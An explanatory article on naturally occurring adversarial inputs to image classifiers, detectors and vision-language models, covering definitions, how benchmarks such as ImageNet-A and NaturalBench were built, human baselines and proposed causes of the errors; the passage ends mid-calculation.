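# Naturally occurring adversarial inputs in image benchmarks and deployed perception systems

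## What is a naturally occurring adversarial input?

A naturally occurring adversarial input, or natural adversarial input, is an ordinary photograph or camera frame that a computer vision model gets badly wrong, although a person can easily tell what it shows and nobody altered or arranged it to cause the mistake. For example, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) reported in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that a widely used image classifier labelled a photograph of a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face.

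The word "adversarial" comes from a better-known kind of failure, in which an attacker computes an input that will fool a model and deliberately supplies it. A naturally occurring adversarial input arises without an attacker, so its importance depends heavily on how often it occurs.

### What vision models output

An image classifier takes a picture and picks one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers, has 1,000 labels. The classifier computes a score for every label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The label with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability is the model's confidence. If the picture shows something that isn't on the list, the classifier still divides all of the probability among the listed labels.

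A model's confidence is one of its outputs and can be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the standard that answers given with 60% confidence should be correct 60% of the time. A model that meets this standard would err on about six in every 10,000 answers given with 99.94% confidence, and the candle would have to be one of those six.

An object detector takes an image that may contain several objects and outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, counted two boxes as a match when their overlap was more than half of the total area they covered together. They looked for mistakes made with confidence above 0.8, which were either a wrong label on a matched box or a box that matched nothing.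 In one photograph, the detector drew a box around a shark, whose fin looks rather like an airplane's tail, and labelled it "airplane". "Shark" was not among the detector's 80 labels, so it should not have drawn a box. Detectors also miss objects entirely. Lau and colleagues found such misses common in crowded scenes but did not collect them, so their dataset does not measure a kind of failure that matters a good deal on a road.

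### Crafted adversarial examples

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified very slightly, intending to make a classifier misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In the standard illustration, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a classifier labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after such a change.

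Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe for making them, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label and θ the model's internal parameters. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss. The method keeps only the gradient's sign, up or down, and shifts each pixel that way by the same small amount ε, so all the changes push towards error at once. In one test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

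Such changes can still fool a classifier after the image is photographed. Kurakin and colleagues photographed crafted images with a mobile phone and found that an ImageNet classifier still misclassified a large fraction of the photographs.

The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. An unmodified photograph does not meet that definition, however wrong the model's output is, so the candle would count as an ordinary error.

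### Four conditions

An input is a natural adversarial input for a given model when it meets four conditions:

1. It is unmodified. Nobody has changed the picture to affect the model, although routine steps such as compression and resizing are allowable.
2. Nobody made the input, or placed anything in the scene, to deceive.
3. A person can see easily what it shows.
4. The model gets it badly wrong.

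The words "for a given model" belong to the definition, since another model may read the same picture correctly.

Suppose an attacker sticks a printed pattern on a stop sign to make a passing car's camera system misread it. The camera frame meets the first condition because it is unmodified, but it fails the second because the attacker put the pattern there to cause the error. If a shopkeeper had stuck an advertisement in the same place and the system had made the same mistake, the frame would count as naturally occurring.

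Hendrycks et al. and Lau et al. both note that an attacker could use existing photographs that a model already gets wrong, without altering them. These photographs are still natural adversarial inputs, because the definition concerns where an input came from, not who later uses it.

The third condition excludes a photograph so blurred that people cannot agree on what it shows, because a model's mistake on it reveals little. It is harder to decide whether to exclude a slightly blurred one. Hendrycks and colleagues kept some defocused and foggy pictures in ImageNet-A, their collection of 7,500 natural adversarial images, and considered them part of its realism. Lau and colleagues were stricter and had annotators screen out objects that looked blurry or were partly hidden.

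A wrong label can make automatic scoring count a correct output as an error. If a photograph of a rhinoceros is labelled "elephant" and the model outputs "rhinoceros", the fourth condition fails because the model classified the picture correctly. Incomplete labels cause the same problem for detectors. If annotators drew a box around a rider but forgot the horse, a correct "horse" box is scored as a false positive.

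These exclusions can remove most candidate images. Lau and colleagues began with 43,860 images on which their detector had apparently made at least one high-confidence mistake. Five annotators reviewed each case and decided by majority vote, discarding those with wrong labels, badly fitting boxes, or blurred or hidden objects, and those where the object was only depicted, as in a drawing or on a billboard. This left 7,934 images (18.1%), so counting every candidate would have overstated the number of natural adversarial inputs, by their criteria, more than fivefold.

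"Badly wrong" has no sharp boundary. Many people would confuse a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier, but few would mistake a Persian cat for a candle, a contrast that Hendrycks and colleagues use. High confidence makes an error worse, and Lau and colleagues required it. But an absurd prediction made with low confidence is still a failure to recognize the image.

### Two published definitions

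The term had an earlier and rather different meaning. To craft an adversarial example, an attacker usually adds an imperceptible change to an image that a model classifies correctly, so that the model gets it wrong. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) tried the reverse on networks that classify facial attributes, such as whether a person is young or is wearing a hat. They took images that the networks misclassified and searched for an imperceptible change that would correct the result. If such a change existed, they called the original image a natural adversarial image.

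In symbols, a misclassified picture x′ with correct label y qualifies if some change η gives f(x′) ≠ y and f(x′ + η) = y, where f is the model's answer, and if the two pictures are similar enough. For similarity they used a score that first aligns the pictures and then compares their structure, with 0.95 as the cutoff. (The 2016 paper prints the inequality the wrong way round; the journal version of 2018 corrects it.)

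Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the requirement of an imperceptible change and defined natural adversarial examples as "real-world, unmodified, and naturally occurring examples that cause classifier accuracy to significantly degrade".

| | Rozsa and colleagues, 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A picture that the model misclassifies | A real, unmodified picture that the model misclassifies |
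| Further test | An imperceptible change corrects the answer | People review the picture and confirm that it is valid and clear |
| What the test picks out | Errors that lie very near a correct answer | Errors that a person would find plain |

An image can meet one definition without meeting the other. The candle meets the 2019 definition whether or not a tiny change to the image would correct the error. A face that a network wrongly labels as not having a big nose may meet the 2016 definition, even though two people might well disagree about whether the nose is big.

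Later authors have mostly built on the 2019 meaning, and the four conditions follow it too, but usage still varies. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes these inputs as ones that models misclassify confidently. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) formally defines them as all realistic images that the model misclassifies, which does not distinguish natural adversarial examples from ordinary errors.

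### What the 73% figure counts

Rozsa and colleagues also reported that their natural adversarial images made up nearly 73% of the training images that the networks misclassified, not 73% of all images.

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) give the counts in the journal version, *Facial Attributes*. They tested 40 networks, each answering a different yes-or-no question, on 1,000 pictures drawn at random from the training set. Of the 40,000 resulting decisions, 3,790 were wrong. An imperceptible change to the picture could correct 2,753 of these, which is 72.6% of the errors and 6.9% of all decisions.

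The two shares can move in opposite directions, as results for other networks on the same pictures show. Networks trained with a different loss function made 2,892 errors, of which 89.0% were correctable. A single network that answered all 40 questions together made 2,712 errors, of which 95.0% were correctable. Correctable errors thus rose from 73% to 95% of all errors but fell from 6.9% to 6.4% of all decisions. Someone who looked only at the share of errors would conclude that the problem had grown.

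Some correct decisions were also close to the opposite answer. With the original networks, an imperceptible change could overturn 36.6% of them. The team was more surprised that further training left so many of the correctable errors in place, even though the networks were learning from the same pictures. There were 2,918 such errors after two passes through the training data and 2,753 at the end of training, and 1,639 were present at both points.

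The 6.9% is at best a loose guide to natural adversarial inputs as defined by the four conditions. The procedure did not have people confirm that the answer was obvious, and some of the questions, such as whether a face is attractive, hardly have an obvious answer. It also set no minimum severity for errors.

### Error rate, prevalence and accuracy on a hard set

Three numbers get mixed up in discussions of these inputs.

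A model's error rate is the share of inputs from some source that it gets wrong. Prevalence is the share of inputs from the same source that are natural adversarial inputs for that model. The model gets every natural adversarial input wrong, so prevalence cannot exceed the error rate. It will usually be lower, because many errors are close calls or involve pictures that people also struggle with. Under the broad 2024 definition, which counts every misclassified realistic image, the two would be equal and a separate term would be unnecessary.

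The remaining number is a model's accuracy on a collected set of natural adversarial inputs. It doesn't show how many ordinary pictures the collectors passed over to find these inputs.

Suppose a model classifies 100,000 photographs and gets 10,000 wrong, an error rate of 10%. Reviewers find that 2,000 of the errors are both obvious to people and serious, so prevalence is 2%. They put those 2,000 photographs into a test set, on which the model's accuracy is zero because the set contains only photographs it misclassified. If they had found only 20 such photographs, prevalence would have been 0.02%, but accuracy on the set would still have been zero. A second model might do better on the set, because it need not share all of the first model's mistakes, but its score would not measure prevalence either.

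### Why prevalence matters

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a model's weak spots do harm when nobody is looking for them. Rarity is poor protection against a determined attacker, who needs to find only one input that works and can then reuse it. Without an attacker, a weak spot causes harm only when ordinary life produces an input that triggers it. Some think this happens too seldom to set such failures apart from the everyday errors that any system makes, while others think a widely used system meets so many inputs that even rare failures keep happening. The size of the disagreement depends on how common these inputs are where people use the systems and how much harm each misreading does.

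## How are natural adversarial image sets built?

Much of the evidence on natural adversarial inputs comes from test sets that researchers built for the purpose. They usually start with a large pool of ordinary photographs, run a model on them and keep only those the model gets wrong. This method is called adversarial filtering, and the model used to select the photographs is called the filter model.

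People who build language datasets were already filtering out the easiest questions. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest images, leaving out those of middling difficulty as well. The choices that they and later teams made in building their sets affect what a score on each set can mean.

### ImageNet-A, step by step

The procedure for ImageNet-A had six steps.

1. Choose the classes. The team picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, aiming for a list on which any mix-up would be egregious. They avoided rare classes ("snow leopard"), classes that had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), very broad ones ("spiral") and ones that often form the backdrop of a picture ("valley"). They also avoided groups that tend to overlap, such as "sink", "medicine cabinet", "pill bottle" and "band-aid".
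2. Download candidates. They collected photographs for each class from iNaturalist, where users post and label pictures of wildlife, from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. Users' own labels and tags supplied the presumed correct answer. ImageNet's own test set was too small to use, because some classes would have had no pictures left after the next step.
3. Run the filter models. Both were ResNet-50s, a widely used type of image classifier. One had received extra training on the 200 classes alone. The other was an ordinary ImageNet classifier whose scores for the remaining 800 classes the team ignored. Each model classified ten crops of every picture, and the team dropped the picture if either model got any crop right.
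4. Apply a confidence cut. They also dropped a picture if either model gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
5. Limit repeated mistakes. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, came up again and again. The team kept at most 15 pictures of each.
6. Select by hand. Graduate students went through the resulting shortlist and chose 7,500 pictures that were correctly labelled, clear and free of objects from other classes.

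A picture passed step 3 only if the two models misclassified all 20 crops between them. In ordinary use a classifier is often given a single crop, so this rule discards some pictures that the same model would normally get wrong.

The 15% cutoff applies only to the probability assigned to the correct class. An image stays in the set if the models assign 5% to the correct class and 20% to their top answer, a wrong one, with the rest spread thinly over other classes, even though they have low confidence in every class. An image is removed if they assign 16% to the correct class and 80% to a wrong one. High confidence was therefore not required for inclusion, although ImageNet-A does contain errors made with very high confidence, such as the candle labelled as a jack-o'-lantern.

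The filter models could choose only among the 200 classes, so every wrong answer is one of the other 199. The errors are therefore serious mainly because of which classes were chosen, but some possible errors are still mild. The paper's appendix prints two class lists, and the one that fits the stated rules includes both "cabbage butterfly" and "lycaenid", another kind of butterfly. (The other list contains "snow leopard", which the team says it avoided.) Confusing two butterflies, or a Persian cat with a lynx, is a much milder error than mistaking a candle for a pumpkin.

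The cap of 15 kept a few common confusions from filling much of the set, so the errors are very varied. Even with the cap, the dragonfly shortlist held 1,452 pictures, so the filter models must have given dragonflies at least 97 different wrong labels. But the cap also means that nobody can use ImageNet-A to work out which mistakes a ResNet-50 makes most often.

The hand selection took several months. Many photographs on the web show more than one kind of object, and a classifier that names the other object has not really made a mistake. The students memorized the classes to notice such cases. In the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, team member Basart (2021) explains that a "high-quality" picture had to show a single, recognizable instance of its class, and that the students might review more than 1,000 pictures for one class. They picked 80 dragonfly pictures and could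 have picked hundreds more with more time. The size of ImageNet-A thus reflects how much work a few students could do, as well as how many failures the filter models produced.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how much ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet. This metric compares statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images, and a larger value means a greater difference. The distance is about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. This is a large distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Filtering may not account for all of the shift, since photographs from iNaturalist and Flickr might differ from ImageNet's even without it. Separating the two causes would require also measuring the distance between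 ImageNet and the unfiltered downloads.

### Confident answers about unknown objects

ImageNet-A contains familiar kinds of objects in pictures that models tend to misclassify. The same team built ImageNet-O to test what a classifier does with an object it has no label for. None of its labels can be right, so a good classifier should give them all low confidence.

To build ImageNet-O, the team started with ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection, and removed all pictures in the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes. They ran a ResNet-50 on the rest and kept the pictures that it assigned to an ordinary ImageNet class with high confidence, though they give no threshold in their description of the procedure. Then they selected 2,000 clear pictures by hand. As with ImageNet-A, they fixed 200 classes that a tested model is supposed to recognize. One of these is triceratops, and ImageNet-O has pictures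 of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks similar but is not an ImageNet class.

Earlier tests of this kind used textures, landscapes or computer-generated noise as the unknown material. A model can recognize some of that material as foreign from small local patterns, without understanding what the picture shows. ImageNet-22K was built the same way as the ordinary ImageNet classes, so its pictures differ from theirs mainly in subject. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for a model that has trained on ImageNet-22K, which limits its use with models trained on broader collections.

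For object detectors, Lau and colleagues built Natural Adversarial Objects, which includes both errors on classes the detector was trained on, such as a car labelled "motorcycle", and errors on classes it wasn't, such as a shark labelled "airplane". They required high confidence in the wrong answer, which ImageNet-A did not.

The pictures came from the training portion of OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects of 600 classes. The filter model was EfficientDet-D7, a detector trained on MSCOCO, a standard dataset with 80 classes. This mismatch in classes causes many errors. MSCOCO's photographs came from Flickr searches for its 80 classes, and because "fish" was not one of them, the dataset has few underwater pictures for a detector to learn from.

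It is debatable how much such an error reflects poor visual recognition rather than the detector's limited set of categories. Lau and colleagues therefore proposed two scoring methods, one that counts a confident box around an object outside those categories as a mistake and one that ignores it.

The boxes in OpenImages were incomplete, so a new group of annotators took the pictures that had passed the annotators' vote and drew boxes around every object in the 80 MSCOCO classes. Reviewers then corrected their work and made the final decision in disagreements. All of these workers had to pass quizzes before they could start, and they were removed from the job if their scores fell.

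The finished set has 9,943 labelled objects in 7,934 pictures, or about 1.25 per picture, compared with about 7.4 in MSCOCO's validation set. Two of the rules probably contribute to the gap. Annotators discarded partly hidden objects, and objects outside the 80 classes received no box. The set has far less of the clutter found in camera images of a busy street.

### Pairs of pictures and questions

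*NaturalBench* (2024) extends the idea to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Each adversarial input is an image paired with a question that people can answer easily but models cannot.

A model can often guess the answer to a question about a picture without seeing the picture. One earlier benchmark includes the question "Is there a black giraffe in the image?", and general knowledge about giraffes suggests the answer. In the same benchmark, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. *NaturalBench* addresses this by grouping two similar pictures with two questions whose answers differ between the pictures.

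The team found the pictures using models that score how well an image matches a caption. Let S(i, t) be the score for image i and caption t. Given two photographs i₀ and i₁ with captions t₀ and t₁, a model matches them correctly if S(i₀, t₀) and S(i₁, t₁) are both greater than S(i₀, t₁) and S(i₁, t₀). Otherwise, the pair is a mismatch. From Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, the team gathered about 2,000 pairs that two such models, CLIP and BLIP-2, had mismatched. Annotators removed about 800 pairs in which one caption described both pictures.

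The team then gave ChatGPT the two captions and asked it to write one question with the answer "yes" for the first caption and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. They modified the instruction for multiple-choice questions. Two annotators looked at the actual pictures and chose between the two possible answers and "unanswerable". The team kept a question only if both annotators chose the correct answer, and otherwise asked ChatGPT for a replacement, up to three times. This check rejected questions such as whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, because the motorcyclists in both pictures were wearing one.

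With this arrangement, a model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer to a question for both of them, so it must be wrong about one. It gets half of the individual answers right but scores zero on "group accuracy", which awards a point only when all four answers in a group are correct. Random guessing gets all four right with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. The team checked the design by training GPT-3.5, a text-only model, on the questions and answers without pictures. It never beat chance on *NaturalBench*, but on earlier benchmarks it did much better than chance and sometimes matched a model trained with the pictures.

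This adversarial filtering is gentler than that used for ImageNet-A. CLIP's failure to match two captions correctly does not guarantee that another model will answer a question about the pictures wrongly, and the team stresses that it targeted no particular question-answering model. However, the models used for filtering are not fully separate from those tested, because the team also tested BLIP-2, and many of the other tested models use a version of CLIP to process images.

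The photographs are fully natural, but the questions are less so, because one model generated them to bring out a difference between two photographs that another model had confused. The questions are fair and nobody meant them to deceive, but users of a vision-language model might seldom ask them.

The team counts each combination of picture, question and answer as one sample. Of the 10,000 samples, 3,600 came from Flickr30K, 4,000 came from DOCCI, whose captions are more than 100 words long, and 2,400 in Chinese and Hindi came from XM3600. The samples form 2,500 groups of four.

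### Selecting by rarity

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) applied the term "natural adversarial" to medical images of unusual anatomy. Its image set, AdversarialAnatomyBench, has 100 images of atypical anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. The images cover 20 regions of the body and seven kinds of imaging, from X-rays to ordinary photographs. Each image has a simple question with a definite answer, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on.

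Mayer and colleagues selected images by rarity. Two team members identified unusual conditions and proposed questions, and the team then searched public medical collections for examples. They don't describe using a model's answers to decide which images to keep. The results fit this account. GPT-5 answered about 44% of the atypical questions correctly, whereas a model used to filter out every image it got right would score zero on the remaining set.

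Still, the team chose these images because it expected models to report standard anatomy whatever the image showed. It wrote each question so that the correct answer for the atypical image differed from the answer for most of the population. A model that always describes a textbook body will therefore get the typical images right and the atypical ones wrong. The set focuses on this suspected weakness, but it keeps atypical images that models get right.

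Selecting images by rarity makes it easier to estimate how often such inputs occur, because doctors know roughly how common the conditions are. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined, and about one in 10,000 has organs arranged in mirror image. Mayer and colleagues took these rates from the medical literature, so the rates do not depend on any model. No comparable figure exists for dragonfly photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

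The team removed markings that would give the answer away. Most of the models accept only flat images, so the team used single slices from CT and MRI scans. Where a full scan was available, they consulted a medical student to check that the slice was enough to answer the question. Some of the images came from Radiopaedia, a website where doctors share cases. They may well choose images that show the condition clearly, so these images could be easier to read than those in a clinic.

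### How well people do on these sets

Each set needs some evidence that its pictures are easy for people. Reviewers can throw out unclear pictures during construction, and researchers can measure human accuracy on the finished set. If the same people do both jobs, the measurement is partly circular.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. But the students had memorized the classes and had already rejected the pictures they found unclear. They also appear to have reviewed one class at a time, and deciding whether a picture shows a dragonfly is easier than choosing among 200 classes, as a classifier must. All of this should raise the estimate. Even if the estimate is accurate, the students would misclassify about 750 of the pictures they chose.

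An independent human baseline would need labellers who had no part in selecting the pictures. They would have to learn the 200 classes first, because someone who has never heard of a leafhopper or a marimba can't name one even in a clear picture. They would then label the pictures without seeing the users' tags, with ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes mixed in. Their errors on the ordinary pictures would help estimate how many mistakes come from the labelling task itself. Several people would need to label each picture, so that researchers could exclude the pictures most people got wrong and score models on the rest.

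For *NaturalBench*, three people who had not checked the questions took the test. They got 97.5% of individual answers right, and all four answers right in 92.1% of groups. This is better evidence than the ImageNet-A estimate of 90%, but 97.5% and 90% are not comparable because each *NaturalBench* question has only two possible answers, so a person who guesses will be right half the time.

When annotators voted on Natural Adversarial Objects, they judged whether a proposed label fitted the object inside a bounding box. This is easier than naming the object unaided, as is the students' task of reviewing one class at a time.

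Mayer and colleagues gave their questions to three medical students with little experience of radiology, who averaged 91.2% on typical anatomy and 83.0% on atypical anatomy. Their accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points, compared with 36 for GPT-5. Yet the students got 17% of the atypical images wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the team's description of these cases as visually unambiguous to clinicians. Experienced radiologists might do better, but then "easy for a person" would mean easy for a specialist. The students may also have had an advantage because they could learn to expect abnormality from a set in which half the images were abnormal, while the models answered each question separately.

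The table compares the five sets.

| Set | Source of the images | Filter model | Human check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | Two ResNet-50 classifiers | Graduate students on the team selected the images and estimated their own accuracy at about 90% | 7,500 images |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-22K without the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes | A ResNet-50 classifier | Graduate students on the team selected the images | 2,000 images |
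| Natural Adversarial Objects | OpenImages | EfficientDet-D7, a detector | Five annotators voted on each candidate image | 7,934 images |
| NaturalBench | Flickr30K, DOCCI, XM3600 | Caption-matching models: CLIP and BLIP-2 for Flickr30K, other versions of CLIP for the rest | Two annotators had to agree on each answer; three other people scored 97.5% | 10,000 combinations of image and question |
| AdversarialAnatomyBench | Radiopaedia and other public medical collections | None; selected by rarity | Two team members checked quality; three medical students scored 83.0% on atypical images | 200 images, half of them atypical |

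## Why do these images fool models?

Researchers' explanations rest on two kinds of evidence. Some researchers looked through images that models got wrong and described the patterns they saw, as Hendrycks and colleagues did after viewing tens of thousands of candidates for ImageNet-A. These patterns may be real, but people notice errors they can explain more readily than errors they can't. Other researchers changed one thing, such as an object's background, and measured how the model's output changed. Such experiments give better evidence of a cause, though that cause may account for only a few of the errors.

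### Texture and colour

Pictures of dragonflies led Hendrycks and colleagues to suspect that classifiers rely too heavily on colour and texture. To test the role of colour, they changed the colours in a picture that a classifier had labelled "banana" with high confidence, and the classifier then labelled it correctly. This tested the effect of colour directly, but on only one image.

Lau and colleagues tested the role of texture on a larger scale. They made three swaps of randomly chosen patches inside each bounding box their detector had drawn, then ran the detector again. The swaps break up an object's overall shape but leave its surface texture and small parts intact. Over ten shuffles of each object, the detector's probability for it dropped modestly on average, even though the objects were barely recognizable by shape. For example, the detector still labelled a shuffled shark "airplane".

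Overall shape therefore seems to contribute little to this detector's output. But the test can't separate texture from small parts, because one patch might contain a whole fin. The drop was also modest on ordinary MSCOCO pictures, where the detector does much better. The detector normally seems to rely on local detail, and it makes mistakes when one kind of object has the local detail of another.

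Training a classifier to rely less on texture barely improved its accuracy on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues repainted the training pictures with textures taken from works of art, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A without this training and only 0.13 percentage points more with it. The same method greatly improves accuracy on artificially corrupted pictures, so it does change what a network learns. These results suggest that texture is not the main cause of the errors on ImageNet-A, though it may still contribute to many of them.

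### Background

Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers strongly associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys. They argued that this happens because a classifier learns to connect a whole picture with one label, so whatever often appears beside an object can become evidence for it. They supported this with examples and heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affected the output.

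In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues found a feeder in about 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds and part of one in another 15%. They then collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, which four ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Two of these photographs also showed bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet label. The classifiers also labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". Because the team chose photographs that all four classifiers misread, the photographs show that a feeder can be enough to trigger the label, but not how often this happens.

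The team also intervened inside the models. A classifier's score for a class, before conversion into a probability, can be written as a sum:

f(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

Each α is the contribution of one pattern that varies across the training pictures of that class. For hummingbirds, one of these patterns is the feeder. A researcher inspected the strongest patterns for every ImageNet class and marked those that showed something other than the object. A colleague checked the marked patterns, and the two agreed on 322 in 233 classes. The correction, called SpuFix, subtracts a marked pattern's contribution whenever it is positive, so a feeder can no longer raise the score for "hummingbird".

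To measure the effect, the team used 75 photographs for each of 100 patterns, all showing the pattern without the object. They calculated how often a classifier gave the object's class a higher probability for an ordinary picture of the object than for one of these photographs. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that couldn't tell the two groups apart would score 0.5. With the correction, the score of the ResNet-50 that the team had used to find the patterns rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. This is good evidence that background features cause some errors. Other classifiers improved less. Those trained on the same 1,000 classes without special protection against crafted adversarial examples gained at most 0.025.

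Object detectors, by contrast, seem to rely more on the object than on its background. Lau and colleagues cut out the most confidently detected object in each picture and pasted it onto six new backgrounds: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain and sky. The detector's probability for the object changed little, both on their own dataset and on MSCOCO. They also estimated each pixel's contribution to a detector's output on 1,000 pictures, and for most classes, most of it came from inside the bounding box. When the detector labelled a ceiling fan "airplane", the blades contributed heavily, but the lights in the middle and the indoor setting did not.

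Training probably explains the difference. A classifier's training label doesn't indicate which pixels belong to the hummingbird. Since hummingbird feeders appear only in the hummingbird pictures, using them as a clue improves the classifier's training results. A detector's training data also include a box around each object, and a "hummingbird" box drawn around an empty feeder would count as a mistake. Lau and colleagues attribute the detector's behaviour to this extra information about position and size, but they didn't compare a classifier and a detector trained on the same pictures.

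Ignoring the background can also cause errors. A person unsure about a grey shape with a tail fin would consider that it was underwater, but the detector makes little use of this information.

### Concepts stretched too far

Some errors suggest that the model has learned too broad a version of a concept. Hendrycks and colleagues saw networks label bicycles and even circles as tricycles, and keyboards and calculators as digital clocks. The detector that Lau and colleagues used labelled coins as clocks. Coins and clocks are both round and have characters near the edge, but people easily tell them apart by size and use.

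The evidence for this cause comes mainly from looking at examples, and the cause overlaps with reliance on local detail. A detector that relies on small parts and texture will find clock-like detail on a coin. The detector also had no "coin" label, so its training did little to teach it to tell coins from clocks.

Missing labels account for part of the filter model's low score on Natural Adversarial Objects, but the model also did poorly on the classes it had been trained to find. Lau and colleagues measured mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or draws false boxes. The model scored 53.4 on ordinary MSCOCO pictures. On Natural Adversarial Objects it scored 13.6 when boxes around unlisted objects counted as mistakes and 26.6 when they did not.

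Not every error fits this explanation. Classifiers variously labeled pictures of one swimming alligator as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", and it is hard to see how even a very broad concept of a lynx would include an alligator.

### Small objects and cluttered scenes

A classifier may also fail because the object takes up little of the picture or has other things around it. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared ImageNet-A with ordinary ImageNet pictures and found that ImageNet-A's objects were often smaller and its backgrounds more cluttered or unusual. One classifier labelled a stingray "volcano" with 87.8% confidence, and the heatmap showed that the surroundings played an important part. In a random sample of 100 ImageNet-A pictures, about 70% of the errors had heatmaps that didn't overlap the object.

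The team tested this explanation by locating the objects before classifying them. A detector picked out the 20 regions most likely to contain an object, the classifier EfficientNet-B7 labelled each region, and the system output the label with the highest confidence. For a version of EfficientNet-B7 also trained on crafted adversarial examples (a method called AdvProp), this raised accuracy from 44.70% to 53.95%. Ten volunteers then cropped the objects by hand, which raised accuracy further.

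| Model | Whole picture | Detector locates the object | Person crops the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.70% | 53.95% | 59.63% |

Cropping removes the background, and enlarging the crop to the model's usual input size makes the object bigger. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on crops that kept objects at roughly their original size. Accuracy was 16.94%, compared with 25.17% for enlarged crops, so removing the background produced about two thirds of the gain and enlargement the rest. Size mattered most for small objects. Among 868 objects whose longer side measured between 14 and 28 pixels, doubling the input size raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

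ResNet-50's gains from cropping probably overstate the effect of framing. ImageNet-A was filtered to keep only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, so the model scores zero on whole pictures. It would probably get some of them right with a new crop even if the original framing had not caused the error. EfficientNet-B7's results are a better guide because it wasn't used in the filtering. With AdvProp, it misclassified about 55% of whole pictures and 40% of hand-cropped ones. Cropping thus removed roughly a quarter of its errors, compared with less than a fifth without AdvProp.

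### What remains hard after cropping

Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus to study the errors that framing doesn't explain. They removed pictures in which the object took up less than an eighth of its usual share of an ImageNet picture, and pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly once cropped. They cropped the remaining 3,286 so that each object filled about as much of the picture as it normally does in ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on these pictures, up from 35.48% on the uncropped versions.

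Some of the remaining errors were similar to the earlier ones. ResNet-50 labelled a red fox "flamingo" and a chameleon "lynx", perhaps because of their unusual shapes. It labelled a monarch butterfly "apron", which the team attributed to the gauze above the insect. These explanations are also inferred from examples.

The team also tested people who had never seen ImageNet-A. Four adults trained on 600 ordinary pictures, and the two who then passed a qualifying test classified 600 pictures from ImageNet-A-Plus. They got 79.5% and 76.7% right, far more than the best model. But 47 pictures, or about 8%, defeated both of them, so not all of these pictures are easy for people. ImageNet-A also has some labelling problems. When the volunteers cropped its 7,500 pictures, they discarded 127, including one labelled as an ambulance that didn't show an ambulance.

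### How much can better framing correct?

The crop a person chooses isn't necessarily the best one for a classifier. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) resized each picture to 36 scales and took crops centred on nine positions at each scale, giving 324 versions. They counted a picture as classifiable if the model got at least one version right.

By this measure, ResNet-50 rose from 0.21% to 66.68% on ImageNet-A. ViT-B/32, a classifier with a different design, rose from 9.64% to 78.03%, and CLIP rose from 71.28% to 98.45%. These figures look like strong evidence that framing is the main problem, but 324 attempts give a model many chances to be right by accident. With 200 possible classes, someone guessing independently at random each time would name the right class at least once with probability

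1 − (199/200)³²⁴ ≈ 0.80

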